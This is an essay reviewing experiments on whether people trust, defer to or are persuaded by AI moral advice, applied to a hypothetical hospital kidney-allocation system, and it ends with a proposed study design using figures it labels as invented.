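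The statement didn't specify a kind of justification. Someone who agreed with it might have been satisfied with statistics about reoffending, so the result doesn't show that people want an AI to reason as they do.

People may also overrate the human explanations they are used to. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2024) reviews research in which people worried that they wouldn't understand a medical AI's recommendations as well as a doctor's, but overestimated how well they understood doctors. An AI explanation that sounds like a doctor's could produce the same false sense of understanding.

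### Trust in the adviser

*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four preregistered studies with 2,604 people in Britain. In each of the two largest, about a thousand people read moral dilemmas, such as whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers don't find a group in hiding. They then saw advice attributed to either a human expert or an AI, with a short justification that appealed either to the greater good or to a duty, such as the duty not to kill.

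People trusted the AI less than the human when both gave the same advice. They were less willing to rely on it in future, and would blame someone more for following it. Even those who agreed with the AI's advice expected to agree with its future advice less often than with a human's.

However, the adviser's identity mattered much less than whether people agreed with the advice. The test statistics imply that identity accounted for 1 to 5 per cent of the variation in trust left unexplained by other factors, and agreement for 17 to 28 per cent. If this carries over to hospitals, a family's trust in the system will depend heavily on whether their relative received the kidney.

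In the last study, 377 people compared four unnamed advisers on whether to kill one person to save others. One always recommended killing, and another never did. A third changed its answer when the number of lives at stake rose from five to a thousand, and a fourth changed its answer when the person deciding was a woman instead of a man. Almost half (48.5 per cent) thought the adviser who always recommended killing was the most likely to be an AI. Participants put the most trust in the adviser who never recommended killing, although Myers and Everett had predicted that they would trust the one who responded to the number of lives more.

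A kidney model that adds up life-years may look like the calculating machine people expect. The distrust may not fully apply to it, because when Myers and Everett controlled for agreement, people distrusted advisers for endorsing harm but not for wanting to help strangers impartially. Still, staff might be tempted to mention B's dependents first because that sounds more caring, even when life-years had counted for more.

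Tone also affects how people judge a chatbot. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, people generally found a warm chatbot more trustworthy when little was at stake. In severe cases, they credited a competent-sounding one with more moral agency, particularly when it recommended a difficult trade-off.

### Distrusted advice still changes judgments

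*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in twelve countries generally trusted human advisers more than AI but still moved their moral judgments towards the AI's advice.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found the same gap in everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns a stranger would pay $300. GPT-4o wrote advice for the selfish and the unselfish option, and the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a PhD. The 189 participants rated what should be done on a 100-point scale. Those who read selfish advice gave answers 13 to 15 points more selfish than those who read unselfish advice. Whether the advice was attributed to ChatGPT or the philosopher made no significant difference to these answers, although participants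 rated the philosopher as more reliable.

A bad track record didn't weaken the advice's influence either. In their next experiment, 490 people first answered a dilemma and then asked an "AdviceAI" for help with other problems. It gave half of the people useless answers, such as telling someone with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. Then it advised everyone on the original dilemma. Selfish and unselfish advice moved people about 24 points apart if AdviceAI's earlier answers had been useful and 29 points apart if they had been absurd, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

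These results suggest that distrusting a system may not protect hospital staff from its influence. A doctor could sincerely say that the system is unreliable and still shift their judgment towards its recommendation.

### What the reasons add

People can take advice in two ways. They can *defer*, which means believing something because the adviser says so, as most of us do when a physicist describes exotic states of matter. Or they can judge the adviser's reasons for themselves, in which case a good argument can rightly change their minds even if it comes from a liar.

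To find out which they do, Landes and colleagues had AdviceAI recommend the selfish option to 663 people. With the recommendation, one group read good reasons for it, another read a neutral restatement of the dilemma of about the same length, and a third read absurd reasons, including that the laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated if it sold for only $200.

The absurd reasons moved people about 7 points away from the recommendation. The restatement moved them about 7 points towards it, and the reported averages imply about 10 points for the good reasons, but the difference between the two was not significant. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it. They cite an independent study by Krügel and two co-authors, in which a short justification also didn't make ChatGPT's advice on a sacrificial dilemma more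 persuasive. But Landes and colleagues had about 220 people per group, too few to rule out that good reasons add a few points.

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* reports contrary evidence. 165 people in Russia judged eighteen dilemmas, with a control group doing so without any influence. In one experimental group, six actors on a video call all gave the same scripted answer. In two others, the scripted answer came from a supposed AI, which was really a set of recordings in a synthetic voice. One of these groups heard only the answer, and the other also heard a sentence or two about ethical principles. On twelve of the dilemmas, the scripted answer went against accepted moral norms.

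The paper reports that people conformed to the AI that gave reasons about as much as to the human group, and 0.80 standard deviations more than to the AI that gave none. In the human group, 56 per cent of spoken answers differed from what participants wrote down privately, compared with only 2.6 per cent with the AI that gave reasons. The paper infers that these people had genuinely changed their minds. They may well have been sincere, but they could have sincerely deferred to the AI without weighing its reasons.

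The paper also describes its measure of conformity inconsistently. It counts a small distance from a set of "predicted" answers as conformity, but says that these came from the control group, whose answers the script was supposed to contradict. If so, a small distance would mean less conformity. The predicted answers were probably the scripted ones, but the result needs a clearer replication before anyone relies on it.

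If it holds, the two studies may still be compatible. Selling a laptop for more money is sensible enough that people can accept the suggestion without a reason. The scripted answers in the Russian study were meant to be objectionable, and several interviewees who heard them without reasons decided the AI was badly trained. Adding a sentence about minimising harm may have been enough to make the same answers seem acceptable. Explanations would then have the most influence where people ought to be suspicious. Neither study tested this directly, and the studies also differed in language, setting and how much the AI said.

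### Do changed views last?

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One argued from *deontological* principles, which forbid certain acts whatever their results, and the other from utilitarian ones. In the first experiment, 124 people judged twenty dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all twenty alone again.

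The researchers scored people's leanings with *process dissociation*, a method that separates two motives which a single answer would mix together. In ten dilemmas a harmful act would produce a greater benefit, so the theories conflict. In the other ten the benefit is too small, so both theories reject the act. If R₁₀ is the share of harmful acts someone rejects when the theories conflict and R₂₀ is the share they reject when the theories agree, the standard formulas are

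utilitarian score U = R₂₀ − R₁₀

deontological score D = R₁₀ / (1 − U)

Someone who rejects five of the ten conflicting acts and nine of the ten others has U = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and D = 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. A perfect utilitarian has U = 1, which makes the formula for D divide by zero, so Lyu and colleagues left out the few people who answered that way.

Each chatbot strengthened the leaning it argued for. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their deontological scores and 0.98 in their utilitarian scores. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. However, participants saw the same twenty dilemmas every time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers. Using new dilemmas in the final test would show whether participants had retained the principles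 themselves.

Their second experiment tested whether changes in people's moral views carry over to their policy views. It had 274 American participants, including a control group that never used a chatbot. After the dilemmas, everyone rated their agreement with eleven proposed policies, such as compulsory organ donation and mandatory vaccination, and said how likely they were to vote for each. The deontological chatbot raised people's deontological scores by 0.77 standard deviations compared with the control group. Through this shift, it had significant negative indirect effects on agreement with ten of the policies and on voting intentions for all eleven. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant indirect effects on either.

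An indirect effect combines the chatbot's effect on people's leanings with the relationship between those leanings and their policy views. The experiment randomised only the chatbot, so that relationship could reflect other differences between people, such as religion. Directly comparing the groups' policy ratings would be stronger evidence. The votes were also hypothetical, so it is unclear whether real decisions would change.

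### When the model learns from people it has influenced

Lasting shifts would create a problem for a hospital that updates its model. Suppose doctors read for a year that a dependent counts as much as two and a half years of life, and gradually come to agree. If the hospital then fits the model to their latest choices, the model will look more accurate because the doctors moved towards it. To detect this, the hospital could keep asking some doctors for judgments before they see any advice.

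People may also change their answers deliberately when they know that an AI will learn from them. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool tested this in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024). Participants played a game in which one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. Some knew that their answers would train an AI to make proposals. These participants changed their behaviour to teach it to be fair, whether or not they stood to benefit, and still behaved this way when they knew they were no longer training it.

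This was a game about money, but people might also change their choices about kidneys if they knew those choices would become policy. The changed answers may be better evidence of the policy they want, but worse evidence of how they would judge a single case.

### Helping people reason or doing it for them

Some evidence suggests that people think about what an AI tells them. In Landes and colleagues' experiment, absurd reasons backfired, which could only happen if people read them. One interviewee in the Russian study had considered an act categorically wrong until the AI pointed out that everyone involved had been in the same position. Explanations should prompt this kind of reflection. Landes and colleagues also cite research by Costello and two co-authors, in which short conversations with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect had not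 changed significantly two months later. But conspiracy theories make factual claims that evidence can refute, so this doesn't show that an AI's moral reasons work the same way.

There is more direct evidence that people defer. When Landes and colleagues removed the reasons from the advice, it remained about as persuasive. Participants said that advice with good reasons had made them rethink more, but their views hadn't moved significantly further. Asking staff or families whether an explanation helped them think is therefore a poor way to find out whether it did.

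Landes and colleagues worry about this deference even when the advice is right, because people who defer don't develop their own moral understanding. The more immediate danger for the hospital is that someone checking for obvious nonsense would catch a sentient laptop but would probably miss a table that lists two dependents for B when she has one.

The participants in these experiments judged other people's dilemmas, usually for a small payment. People might check an explanation more carefully if their own chance of getting a kidney depended on the decision. A's family has a strong motive to look for mistakes, but also has a motive to reject a sound decision. A doctor who reads twenty such explanations a week may have neither motive.

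### Telling informed acceptance from persuasion

An experiment could separate the two by pairing sound and unsound recommendations with good and bad explanations. Moral cases have no established correct answers, but participants can supply a standard by stating beforehand what should count and how much. A recommendation is sound if it follows that standard. It would be unsound if, for instance, it favoured C because of D's burglary when the participant had said that old convictions shouldn't matter.

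A good explanation would be faithful to the system, even when it relied on considerations the participant would object to. A bad explanation would be just as long and use equally familiar moral terms, but would get the facts or their importance wrong. All participants would have the patients' files to check the explanation against. The invented figures below show the share of participants who would accept the recommendation.

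| What participants see | If they evaluate the reasons | If any fluent explanation persuades them |
|---|---|---|
| Sound recommendation, no explanation | 60% | 60% |
| Sound recommendation, good explanation | 80% | 80% |
| Sound recommendation, bad explanation | 50% | 80% |
| Unsound recommendation, no explanation | 50% | 50% |
| Unsound recommendation, good explanation | 20% | 70% |
| Unsound recommendation, bad explanation | 40% | 70% |

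If people evaluate the reasons they are given, good explanations widen the gap in acceptance between sound and unsound recommendations from 10 percentage points to 60. If any fluent explanation persuades them, acceptance rises by 20 points for sound and unsound recommendations alike, and the gap stays at 10. A hospital that tested only sound recommendations with good explanations would see 80 per cent acceptance in both cases, and might wrongly conclude that its explanations worked.

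The researchers could show half the participants a readable model's table and the other half a language model's paragraph about the same decision. They could then ask everyone what the decision would have been if B had had only one dependent. People who followed the explanation should be able to answer, while those who merely found it agreeable would have to guess.

None of the experiments above uses this full design, and none tests a readable model of moral judgment. Landes and colleagues come closest, but their AdviceAI recommended the selfish option whenever they varied the reasons. The Russian study's data may already answer part of the question. Its AI gave the accepted answer on six of the eighteen dilemmas and an objectionable one on the other twelve. Comparing how much its reasons raised agreement in each group would show whether they helped people distinguish accepted answers from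 objectionable ones.
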